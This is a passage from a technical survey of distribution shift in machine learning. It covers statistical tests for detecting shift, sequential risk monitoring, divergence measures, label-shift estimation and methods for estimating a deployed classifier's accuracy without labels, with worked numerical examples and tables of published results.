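Rabanser and colleagues compared these approaches on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They left the training images unchanged and altered the test images in ten ways. These included three strengths of random noise, three strengths of rotation, shifting and zooming, and small adversarial changes calculated to fool a classifier. They also removed some images of one class and combined changes in the images with changes in the classes. In most cases they varied the share of images affected, from 10% to 100%.

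Each test had a 5% false alarm rate. The table gives the share of shifts that the tests detected on average, by the number of deployment images:

| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predicted probabilities (KS) | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model's predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels (KS) | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels (MMD) | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
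| Images compressed by an untrained network (MMD) | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the model's predicted probabilities did best overall, even though many of the shifts were not label shifts. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer but improved with more.

These averages depend on which shifts the researchers chose. The test on predicted probabilities detected the shift every time with 20 images when all the test images were zeros and some were also rotated, moved and zoomed. When the only change was that some zeros were missing, it detected the shift 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. It detected the faintest noise 10% of the time with 10,000 images.

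The ranking did not hold up in a later comparison on shifts that arose naturally. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, used a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, tissue slides from different hospitals, and records of heart patients from different countries. With 50 deployment records and a 5% false alarm rate, three of the existing methods had the following power:

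| | New photographs | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's outputs | 12% | 87% | 46% |
| Domain classifier | 4% | 59% | 98% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 5% | 69% | 27% |

On the heart patients' data, the domain classifier did much better than the test on outputs, but on the slides it did worse. Some of its advantage on the heart data may come from its use of decision trees, since most of the other methods used a neural network. On the new photographs, the domain classifier and MMD raised an alarm about as often as they would have with no shift, although the shift noticeably reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers.

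### Significant differences and harmful ones

A significant result shows that two data sets differ, but the difference may not affect the model. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, which are supposed to be a random split. The 6s in the training set lean slightly to the right. A KS test on the pixels of the 6s gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, far below the threshold of 0.05/784, which corrects for testing 784 pixels, but the difference did not harm the model. In another experiment, they trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one half of a circle and tested it on views from the other half. Their tests detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not fall.

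With enough records, a test will flag almost any difference. Suppose a slight change in lighting lets a domain classifier be right 51% of the time. With 200 held-out records, this is only 0.3 standard deviations above chance, but with 40,000 it is 4.

A test on a small sample can miss a harmful shift. Suppose 5% of deployment cases are of a new kind that the model always gets wrong, so its accuracy falls by almost five points. Even a perfect domain classifier can recognise only these cases, and its best guess for every other record is that it came from the training data. With batches of equal size, it is right 52.5% of the time. The test needs about 1,600 held-out records for that score to be two standard deviations above chance.

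To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the records that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment, then checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this gave a good estimate of accuracy with labels for only one in 100 to one in 1,000 records. But these records are the least typical. In the example above, they would all be of the new kind, and the model would get every one wrong even though its overall accuracy fell by only five points.

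A test on inputs alone cannot detect a pure concept shift, such as a change in which salaries count as high, because only the labels change. Adding the labels to a domain classifier's inputs lets it detect the shift, but it will also respond to any change in salaries. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) removes this effect by weighting one data set by the density ratio, so that each salary is equally common in both. If the chance of each label given the salary is unchanged, every classifier then has an expected weighted accuracy of 50%, and an accuracy clearly above that indicates concept shift. The method needs labels from both data sets and a good estimate of the density ratio.

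### Testing again and again

Developers usually want to monitor a model continuously, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the data distribution doesn't change and a developer runs an independent test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

A Bonferroni correction can spread the 5% chance of a false alarm over an unlimited number of tests by making each one stricter than the last. Under one scheme, the test in week 52 would need a p-value below about 0.00001 to detect a difference. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that these corrections greatly reduce the tests' power. Successive tests reuse most of the same data, and the corrections don't account for this overlap.

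Other methods are based on betting. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets against the claim that a model's error rate is at most 10%. After each labelled case, the gambler's money is multiplied by 2.8 if the model was wrong and by 0.8 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a lower error rate, the gambler loses money on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, implies that if the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A developer can therefore check the total after every case and raise an alarm when it reaches 20 dollars, without correcting for the repeated checks. If the true error rate is 30%, the alarm takes a little over 20 cases on average.

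Podkopaev and Ramdas test for an increase in risk, not for any change in distribution. The developer chooses a tolerance, calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's risk from labelled held-out data, and updates a lower bound on its risk in deployment as labels arrive. The monitor raises an alarm when:

lower bound on R(f, Q) > upper bound on R(f, P) + tolerance

The method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level, whatever form the shift takes. It requires labels, which may arrive late, and a loss with a known maximum, such as the 0-1 loss.

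In one experiment, researchers trained a network on clean MNIST digits and counted a shift as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although people would probably find those images the easiest to read. The researchers also tried conformal test martingales, which use betting to detect any departure from independent, identically distributed draws. The martingales responded similarly to a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They also missed a harmful shift that was present from the first deployment record, because all the records they were tested on came from one distribution.

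The risk monitor can still be slow or miss some harm. In one of the simulations, with 1,000 held-out records, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured error. With the same margin, if a model had a 5% error rate on held-out data and a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor would raise an alarm only when the lower bound on the error rate in use passed 12.5%. If that error rate rose to 11%, the monitor would probably never raise an alarm, although the 6-point increase exceeds the tolerance.

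When the distribution keeps changing, the monitor tracks the average risk over all cases so far, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If the error rate is 5% for 9,000 cases and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 5,400 cases to reach 12.5%. One solution is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test does. A false alarm will then eventually occur, but if each test has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the average wait for one is at least 1,000 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method, whose expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that also aims to limit false alarms and detect harm quickly.

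### Testing for harm without labels

Labels for deployment data can take months to arrive or may never arrive, so Ginsberg and colleagues look for harmful covariate shift by measuring how easily other models can disagree with the deployed one. Their method, Detectron, trains new classifiers of the same type to match the training labels while disagreeing with the deployed model on as many deployment records as possible. Training gives more weight to getting one more training label right than to disagreeing on every deployment record.

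If the training data determine the right answers for the deployment inputs, the new classifiers can disagree on only a few of them. To find out how much disagreement is normal, Detectron repeats the process 100 times on unused records from the training distribution. It raises an alarm if the disagreement in deployment exceeds the disagreement in 95% of these runs. A second version compares how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are.

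With 50 deployment records, the second version had a power of 92% on the new photographs and 100% on both the tissue slides and the heart patients. With only 10 records, its power was 35% on the photographs, 97% on the slides and 45% on the patients. All three shifts were known to reduce accuracy, so these results don't measure how often Detectron would flag a harmless shift.

Detectron can also raise an alarm when the deployed model is right, because it detects disagreement between classifiers rather than error. For example, a model trained on poodles and terriers may correctly recognise Dalmatians as dogs, while another classifier that fits the training data equally well calls them cats. If every classifier of that type made the same mistake, Detectron would have no disagreement to detect.

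*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version called D3M. It draws random variations of the deployed model's last layer instead of training new classifiers, and records the largest disagreement among those variations. It needs no access to the training data after deployment, which helps when those data are private.

With 50 records, D3M's power was 74% on the new photographs, 99% on the slides and 69% on the heart patients. The last figure had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as comparable to the best existing methods, but their comparison favors D3M. They allowed a 10% false alarm rate, while their figures for the other methods are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. They also left out the stronger version of Detectron.

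One test of whether D3M ignores harmless shifts used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, performed clearly worse when older patients were added in deployment, and D3M and the other methods detected the shift.

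The theory behind D3M also implies that the test fails when the alternative models can disagree with the deployed model as much on training inputs as on deployment inputs. The test's power then stays close to its false alarm rate, however many records it uses. Training a more accurate model to deploy makes this failure less likely.

The theory assumes that the correct label for each input never changes. If a new treatment saved half of the patients who would previously have died, but the recorded inputs stayed the same, the models' disagreement would not change. D3M would raise no alarm, even though the hospital's model would predict twice as many deaths as occurred.

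## Measuring the size of a shift

A p-value doesn't measure how large a shift is, because it also depends on the number of records. If women make up 50% of a hospital's training patients and 52% of its patients in deployment, the p-value is about 0.37 with 1,000 records in each batch and below one in a trillion with 100,000. A measure of size should approach a fixed value as the number of records grows. Several measures do, but they can rank the same shifts in different orders.

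### Total variation, Kullback–Leibler and chi-square

Three common measures compare the probabilities that P and Q give to each possible case z:

total variation = ½ Σ |Q(z) − P(z)|

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P = Σ Q(z) · ln(Q(z)/P(z))

chi-square divergence of Q from P = Σ (Q(z) − P(z))² / P(z)

In the earlier hospital example, 50% of patients were ill in training and 10% in deployment. The total variation is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.1 × ln 0.2 + 0.9 × ln 1.8, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The chi-square divergence is 0.16/0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.64. These figures use only the labels, but they also hold for complete records, because under label shift the density ratio of a record depends only on its label.

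Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q. A rise from 50% to 51% counts the same as a rise from 0% to 1%. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio among deployment cases, so it gives more weight to cases that were rare in training. Chi-square divergence gives them even more weight because it squares the differences before dividing by P.

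The table compares the hospital's shift with two others, in which the remaining cases keep their relative proportions:

| | Ill patients fall from 50% to 10% | A rare kind of case rises from 0.1% to 5% | A new kind of case rises from 0% to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence | 0.37 | 0.15 | Infinite |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.64 | 2.40 | Infinite |

The hospital's shift is about eight times as large as the rise in the rare kind of case when measured by total variation, but about a quarter as large when measured by chi-square divergence.

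### What reweighted records are worth

The chi-square divergence has a practical meaning for a developer who reweights training records to match deployment. The hospital would give each ill patient a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each healthy one a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Unequal weights make an average noisier, because it relies more heavily on some of the records. If the outcome has the same variance for every record, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average of this many records:

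effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The density ratio averages 1 over the training distribution, and its square averages 1 plus the chi-square divergence. The effective sample size of n reweighted training records is therefore about n/(1 + chi-square). For the hospital this is n/1.64, or about 61% of n, so its 2,000 training patients have an effective sample size of about 1,220. In the table's middle column, the effective sample size would be 29% of n.

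The direction of the shift also affects the chi-square divergence. If the hospital had trained on data with 10% ill patients and deployed the model where 50% were ill, total variation would still be 0.4, but the chi-square divergence would be 1.78. The effective sample size would be only 36% of the number of records, because each of the few ill patients would need a weight of 5.

*Active Learning under Label Shift* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measures label shift by how far the weights are from 1, which captures the same asymmetry. In its example of 100 records with 99 in one class, making the classes count equally requires a weight of 50 for the single minority record, whereas turning an even split into 99 to 1 requires no weight above 1.98. The asymmetry reverses if the developer collects more records instead of weighting the existing ones. Evening out the first data set takes 98 extra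 records, but making the second match a 99-to-1 split takes 4,900.

### How far the values move

Unlike these measures, Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart values are. If every patient in P is aged 50, the Wasserstein distance is larger when every patient in Q is 90 than when every patient in Q is 51, but the other measures are the same in both cases. If the probability in P were a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance would be the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to form Q. For a single numerical feature, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves, whereas the KS statistic is the largest gap between them.

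In the earlier shop example, demand shifts from between 0 and 100 items a day to between 20 and 120. The total variation is 0.2, and the Wasserstein distance is 20 items. If demand instead moved to between 200 and 300, total variation would reach its maximum of 1 and the Wasserstein distance would be 200. If it moved to between 2,000 and 2,100, total variation would still be 1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 2,000. The KL divergence is infinite in all three cases, because some of the new values were impossible before.

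Wasserstein distance depends on the units of measurement. The same rise in average blood glucose is about 18 when measured in mg/dL and 1 when measured in mmol/L. With several features, the developer also has to decide how many years of age count as much as one unit of glucose. The distance between labels such as "ill" and "healthy" is arbitrary, and if it is set to 1, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of these labels equals their total variation distance.

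### A distance based on classifiers

Total variation is hard to estimate for complicated inputs. If every photograph is unique, the training and deployment batches have none in common, so comparing them directly gives a total variation of 1 even when P equals Q. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples without making assumptions about the distributions.

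Their alternative considers only the differences that a chosen class of classifiers, H, can detect:

d_H(P, Q) = 2 · max over h in H of |P(h(x) = 1) − Q(h(x) = 1)|

This distance can be calculated from the accuracy of a domain classifier. If the best classifier in H is right with probability a on batches of equal size, the distance is 2(2a − 1). It ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it is always right. If H contained every possible classifier, the distance would be exactly twice the total variation.

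The distance therefore depends on H. In the earlier example of the bank, only young applicants owned cars in training, and only old ones did in deployment. A classifier that uses a single feature can't tell training applicants from deployment applicants, so the distance is 0. A linear classifier that uses both features can identify the source of 75% of applicants, so the distance is 1. A decision tree can identify the source of all of them, so the distance is 2.

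Ben-David and colleagues prove a loose limit on how far the measured distance can fall below the true one. For linear classifiers with nine features and 10,000 records in each batch, the true distance could exceed the measured one by about 0.4 at 95% confidence. Finding the best classifier also usually takes too much computation, so developers use the best one they can train, which tends to underestimate the distance when tested on held-out records.

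A second version of the distance uses the sets of inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree, because a model's errors are the inputs on which it disagrees with the correct labels. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended this idea to other loss functions. Its discrepancy distance is the largest difference between P and Q, over all pairs of models in H, in the average loss of one model measured against the other.

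### Density ratios from a domain classifier

A domain classifier's probabilities can also show which inputs have become more common. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of training and deployment records. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a record with input x came from deployment is:

c(x) = Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

Dividing by 1 − c(x), which equals P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), gives the density ratio:

Q(x)/P(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

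If the batches have different sizes, the developer also multiplies by the number of training records divided by the number of deployment records.

The ratio becomes unstable where training records are scarce. A probability of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, while 0.999 gives 999, so a difference of less than one percentage point makes the ratio about ten times larger. If 999 training records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 999, the effective sample size of the 1,000 records is only about 4.

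Lipton and colleagues object that logistic regression has no theoretical guarantee of estimating the weights correctly. The formula is exact only for the true probabilities. A classifier can pick the right data set most of the time and still be far too confident, which would make its weights wrong. Even correct weights add noise, so a developer may prefer the biased but steady results of an unweighted model.

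The effective sample size can also be high when the training data miss some deployment cases entirely. Suppose 5% of deployment cases are of a kind that never occurs in training, and the other 95% are distributed as in training. No training record represents the new cases, so every record has the same density ratio, 0.95. The effective sample size is then 100% of the records, even though the chi-square divergence is infinite. One warning sign is that the ratios average 0.95 over the training records instead of 1. If the ratios are accurate, the shortfall equals the share of deployment cases outside the training support.

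### Estimating label shift from predictions

Under label shift, a developer can estimate the new label proportions without any deployment labels. The method of Lipton and colleagues, mentioned earlier as a test, also measures the size of the change. Suppose the hospital's classifier flags 18% of patients in deployment. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so if q is the share of patients who are ill:

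0.18 = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

The solution is q = 0.08/0.8 = 0.1. Using the 18% as the rate of illness would nearly double the estimate, because half of the flags are false alarms.

With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives one equation for each possible prediction. Let C be the table of how often each prediction occurs together with each true label in held-out training data, and let μ list the share of each prediction in deployment. The ratios w(y) = Q(y)/P(y) satisfy:

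C · w = μ, so w = C⁻¹ · μ

For the hospital, this gives weights of 0.2 for ill patients and 1.8 for healthy ones, as before. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists used an earlier version of the method in 1966 to compare an imperfect screening test with a reference test.

The method is valid only if every label that occurs in deployment also occurs in training, the confusion matrix is invertible (as with the test), and P(x | y) is the same in training and deployment. The new scanner described earlier violates the last condition. It caused the classifier to flag about 26% of patients, from which the hospital would estimate that 20% are ill, although the true figure is still 10%.

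To check the assumption that only the label proportions have changed, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training records with the estimated ratios and comparing their inputs with the deployment inputs, using a kernel as in MMD. If the assumption holds, the two sets of inputs should match apart from sampling error. Comparing only the flags would not test the assumption, because the hospital chose q to reproduce the share flagged. An impossible estimate from a large batch also suggests that the classifier's error rates have changed. For example, the estimate would be −6% if the classifier flagged only 5% of the batch.

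The precision of the estimate depends on how well the classifier separates ill patients from healthy ones. With 1,000 deployment patients and known error rates, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If the classifier flagged 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the margin would be about 31 points, because the hospital would divide by 0.1 instead of 0.8. Lipton and colleagues' error bound also grows with the true weights. They therefore recommend training on equal numbers of each label when the developer can choose the mix and knows nothing about the deployment data.

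### Shifts made of many small changes

Covariate shift and label shift both assume that part of the distribution stays fixed. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, proposed a model in which everything can change slightly. Imagine dividing a population into m small groups of equal size. An independent random factor, with an average of 1 and a variance of v, multiplies each group's share, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. The sample comes from this altered population. If σ is the standard deviation of some quantity in the original population, the variance of its sample average is approximately:

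σ² · (1/n + v/m)

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as n grows, and the second comes from the shift. With v = 1 and m = 10,000, the typical error for a sample of 10,000 records is 0.014σ, compared with 0.010σ without the shift. For a million records, the typical error is still about 0.010σ, ten times what sampling alone would produce.

In this model the ratio v/m is the same for every quantity, so a single number describes the size of the shift. A developer can estimate it from features available in both data sets, by dividing the change in each feature's average by that feature's standard deviation. The estimate indicates how much the average of the unseen labels is likely to have changed. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) shows that the typical change in a subgroup's average label is larger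 than in the whole population's, by a factor of one over the square root of the subgroup's share of the population. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the population and its labels are equally variable, the typical change in its average label is therefore ten times as large.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used the result at one site to predict the result at another, across 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated social science experiments. Even after correcting for recorded differences such as age, gender and education, their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. The relation between the covariates and the outcomes also differed between sites.

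Jin and colleagues measured both shifts in standard deviations and found that the conditional shift was usually smaller than the covariate shift. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much shorter than intervals based on the worst possible shift. The standardisation matters because a large change in age explains little of the difference between two results if the effect barely depends on age.

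The sites in these projects were trying to follow the same procedure, so their differences may well have resembled many small accidents. Jin and colleagues warn that the model may not apply if one study recruits university students and another recruits only middle-aged people. It may also not apply to the new scanner or the failed join, because each is a single change that shifts the affected records in the same direction.

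### Ranking data sources before collecting them

Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, use the random shift model to decide which data to collect. Suppose a developer has n₁ records from the target population and can buy n₂ from a cheaper source whose shift has size s² = v/m. With the best weighting, the combined data are worth about this many target records:

n₁ + 1 / (s² + 1/n₂)

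If s² is 0.01, then 1,000 cheap records are worth about 91 target records, and no number of them is worth more than 100. After the first 1,000, another cheap record adds less than 1% as much as another target record, so it's worth buying only if it costs less than 1% as much.

When there are several sources, a new one may repeat what the developer already has. The "data usefulness coefficient" accounts for this. With one existing data set, it is the squared correlation between two sets of differences, each calculated from the features' averages:

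correlation²(target − current data, new data − current data)

A coefficient of 0.6 means adding the source should remove 60% of the model's excess risk, which is its risk above that of the best model of its kind. Calculating the coefficient requires the average of each feature but no labels, so a developer can rank sources before paying for labels.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler tried to predict incomes in California from 30 Californian records and 1,000 from another state. The coefficient was higher for New York and New Jersey than for Pennsylvania and Ohio, and sources with higher coefficients generally gave lower errors. The method needs more features than candidate sources, and it can be unstable with small samples. The theory does not cover methods such as the random forests used in this experiment, and the exact reduction in risk is hard to predict for them, but the ranking of sources was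 still useful.

### Why a large distance may not matter

Every distance depends on the features used to calculate it. The hospital's shift has a total variation of 0.4 in the labels but 0.32 in the flags, because the flags are an imperfect indicator of illness. It might be zero in patients' eye colour. If the records include a date, and every deployment case is more recent than the training data, the total variation is 1 even if nothing else has changed, in which case a model that ignores the date would be just as accurate as before.

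The total variation between the joint distributions does limit how much a model's error rate can change. The model's errors are an event, and total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event. But a limit can be far from the actual change. For the hospital's shift, the limit is 40 percentage points:

| Classifier | Accuracy in training data | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 90% | 90% |
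| 95% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 90% | 86% |
| Flags everyone | 50% | 10% |
| Flags nobody | 50% | 90% |

The distance is 0.4 in every row, but the change in accuracy ranges from a loss of 40 points to a gain of 40. A distance computed from the inputs alone doesn't even set this 40-point limit, because a pure concept shift can ruin a model's accuracy while leaving that distance at zero.

In their study of plant photographs, Sierra and colleagues directly compared distances with changes in accuracy. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far two distributions are from their average on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that accuracy generally changed less than they expected from the shift in species. They called a shift "strongly biased" if the change in accuracy exceeded the distance. This comparison is partly arbitrary, because a distance of 0.2 need not reduce accuracy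 by 20 points. For the hospital's labels, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.15 and the distance, which is its square root, is 0.38. A 20-point loss of accuracy would therefore count as strong bias if compared with the divergence, but weak bias if compared with the distance.

Better features do not necessarily solve the problem. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tested common distances as predictors of image classifiers' accuracy on new data. Two of them, MMD and the Fréchet distance (a form of Wasserstein distance that treats the features as normally distributed), did not give reliable estimates.

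## Estimating lost performance without labels

The most direct way to measure how much accuracy a model has lost is to label a random sample of deployment cases. When labels are slow or expensive to get, developers would like to calculate the accuracy from the model, some labelled records from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, all of which they already have. No method can do this without an assumption about what has changed.

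### Why the inputs are not enough

Two clinics could receive exactly the same scans, but with each scan that comes from an ill patient in one clinic coming from a healthy patient in the other. A model would give the same answers in both clinics, so if it were right 80% of the time in the first, it would be right 20% of the time in the second. No one could tell the two clinics apart using anything calculated from the scans.

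Less extreme changes cause the same problem. When 10% of patients were ill, the hospital's classifier flagged 18% of them and was right 90% of the time. Suppose it now flags 26%. At least three explanations fit:

| What changed | Share of patients who are ill | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More patients are ill, but ill and healthy patients look the same as before (label shift) | 20% | 90% |
| More patients have scans that lead to a flag, but the chance of illness with or without a flag is the same (covariate shift) | 14% | 86% |
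| A new scanner makes the classifier flag 19% of healthy patients instead of 10% | 10% | 82% |

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this result. Even if a developer knows P(x, y) and Q(x) perfectly, a method that has to work for any classifier can determine accuracy in deployment only if its assumptions leave a single possibility for Q(y | x). Knowing Q(y | x) would also reveal the best possible prediction for every input, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier for deployment. They also showed that a method that is correct under covariate shift gives the wrong answer under label shift, even when the available data are identical, as in the first two rows of the table.

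The label-free alarms described earlier, such as D3M from Nguyen and colleagues, have the same limitation.

### Reweighting the known errors

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. The risk in deployment is:

R(f, Q) = Σ Q(x) · Q(y | x) · L(f(x), y)

Under covariate shift, Q(y | x) equals P(y | x). Making this substitution, then multiplying and dividing by P(x), gives:

R(f, Q) = Σ P(x, y) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · L(f(x), y)

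The deployment risk is therefore an average over the training distribution, with each loss multiplied by the density ratio. A developer can estimate it from n labelled records:

estimated risk = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

In the hospital's original data, 9% of patients were healthy but flagged, and 1% were ill but not flagged. Flagged patients have a weight of 26/18, or 1.44, and the others 74/82, or 0.90. The weighted error is 9% × 1.44 + 1% × 0.90, or about 14%, which matches the 86% accuracy in the second row.

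This estimate is unbiased if each label's chance given the input is the same in training and deployment, the weights are exact, and the model did not train on the labelled records. Every deployment input must also have had some chance of appearing in the training data. In the earlier example, 5% of deployment cases were of an entirely new kind, so every old record had a weight of 0.95. If the model's error rate on old cases is 10%, the weighted estimate is 9.5%, as though the model were right about every new case. If the model is in fact wrong about every new case, the true error rate is 14.5%.

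Under label shift, the same derivation works with Q(y)/P(y) as the weight. If illness has risen from 10% to 20%, ill patients have a weight of 2 and healthy ones 8/9. The weighted error is 1% × 2 + 9% × 8/9, or 10%, as in the first row. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to decide which weights to use.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each label, and the highest one serves as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. But a network calibrated on data from P is often overconfident on data from Q.

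Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), estimates accuracy from a model's confidence without requiring that confidence to be calibrated in deployment. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out records right. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that 100 records, as many as the mistakes, fall below it. If the threshold is 0.7 and 25% of deployment inputs have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The 100 records below the threshold don't have to be the 100 mistakes, because the method only matches the totals.

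Garg and colleagues compared ATC with several alternatives. One reweights the held-out records so that their confidence levels match those in deployment. Another trains two copies of the model with different random seeds and uses the share of inputs on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Before making the estimates, the researchers calibrated the models on held-out data, and this version of ATC uses the spread of the probabilities over all labels in place of the highest one:

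| Deployment data | Reweighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, collected again | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new kinds | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

One way to judge these errors is to work out how many labelled cases would give an equally accurate estimate. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from ten randomly chosen labelled cases is off by about 11 points on average. ATC's estimate for the new kinds of animal, which come from the BREEDS benchmark, is therefore about as accurate as one from ten labelled cases. Matching its accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs would take about 2,100.

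A developer could try to correct a method's errors using other shifted data sets that have labels. Garg and colleagues tried this with a method from Guillory and colleagues. The method estimates accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the known accuracy. Garg and colleagues fitted a correction on familiar kinds of animal and applied it to new kinds. The average error fell from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC's was 10.2 without fitting a correction.

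ATC can fail when a model is confidently wrong about one group. Suppose half of the held-out records belong to group A, where the model is wrong on 5% of records and its confidence is below the threshold on 15%. The other half belong to group B, where it is wrong on 15% and its confidence is below the threshold on 5%. Both shares average 10% across the two groups, so the threshold looks right. If every deployment case belongs to group B, ATC estimates an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 15%. Waterbirds on land could form such a group if the background makes a model confident that they are landbirds.

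If the two shares match within every group, ATC remains accurate however the mix of groups changes. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple model where only the strength of a spurious correlation changes. ATC can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature also covers a narrower range than before. Like tests on the inputs alone, it can't detect a pure concept shift.

### Accuracy on the line

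A developer can look at how other models performed on the same shift instead of studying one model's outputs. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on each of several data sets, then tested them on held-out data from the same distribution (in-distribution) and on data from a different one (out-of-distribution). They plotted each model as a point, with one accuracy on each axis.

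They first converted the accuracies with the probit transform, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. On this scale the points often lay very close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on a new version of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for 162 models on newer satellite images.

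Suppose the line for some shift has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. A model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. The line maps this to 0.78, which corresponds to 78% accuracy on the shifted data. A model with 95% in-distribution accuracy is expected to reach 87%. The loss is predictable for both models, and the better one stays ahead.

Nearest-neighbour models and logistic regression followed the same lines as neural networks. Changing a model's settings, training time or number of training records generally moved it along the line. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports evidence from over 100,000 models and 60 shifts. The earlier paper describes about 3,000 trained models and 100,000 tests of them and their saved checkpoints, so Miller's model count probably includes many versions of the same model.

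In-distribution accuracy did not always predict out-of-distribution accuracy. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had out-of-distribution accuracy anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. For photographs from wildlife cameras, R² was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.536 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. The relationship also failed under some kinds of artificial noise. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can even reverse it, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

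### Agreement between models

Fitting an accuracy line requires labels from deployment, which the developer lacks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. When neural networks follow an accuracy line, their agreement in and out of distribution also tends to follow a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of held-out inputs and 78% of deployment inputs, and another pair agrees on 95% and 87%. These figures give the line from the previous example, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. A network known to be 85% accurate in distribution should then be about 70% accurate in deployment. A developer would use many more pairs and check that they form a line before relying on it. The match between the two lines is specific to neural networks, and the paper does not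 claim that it holds for every shift.

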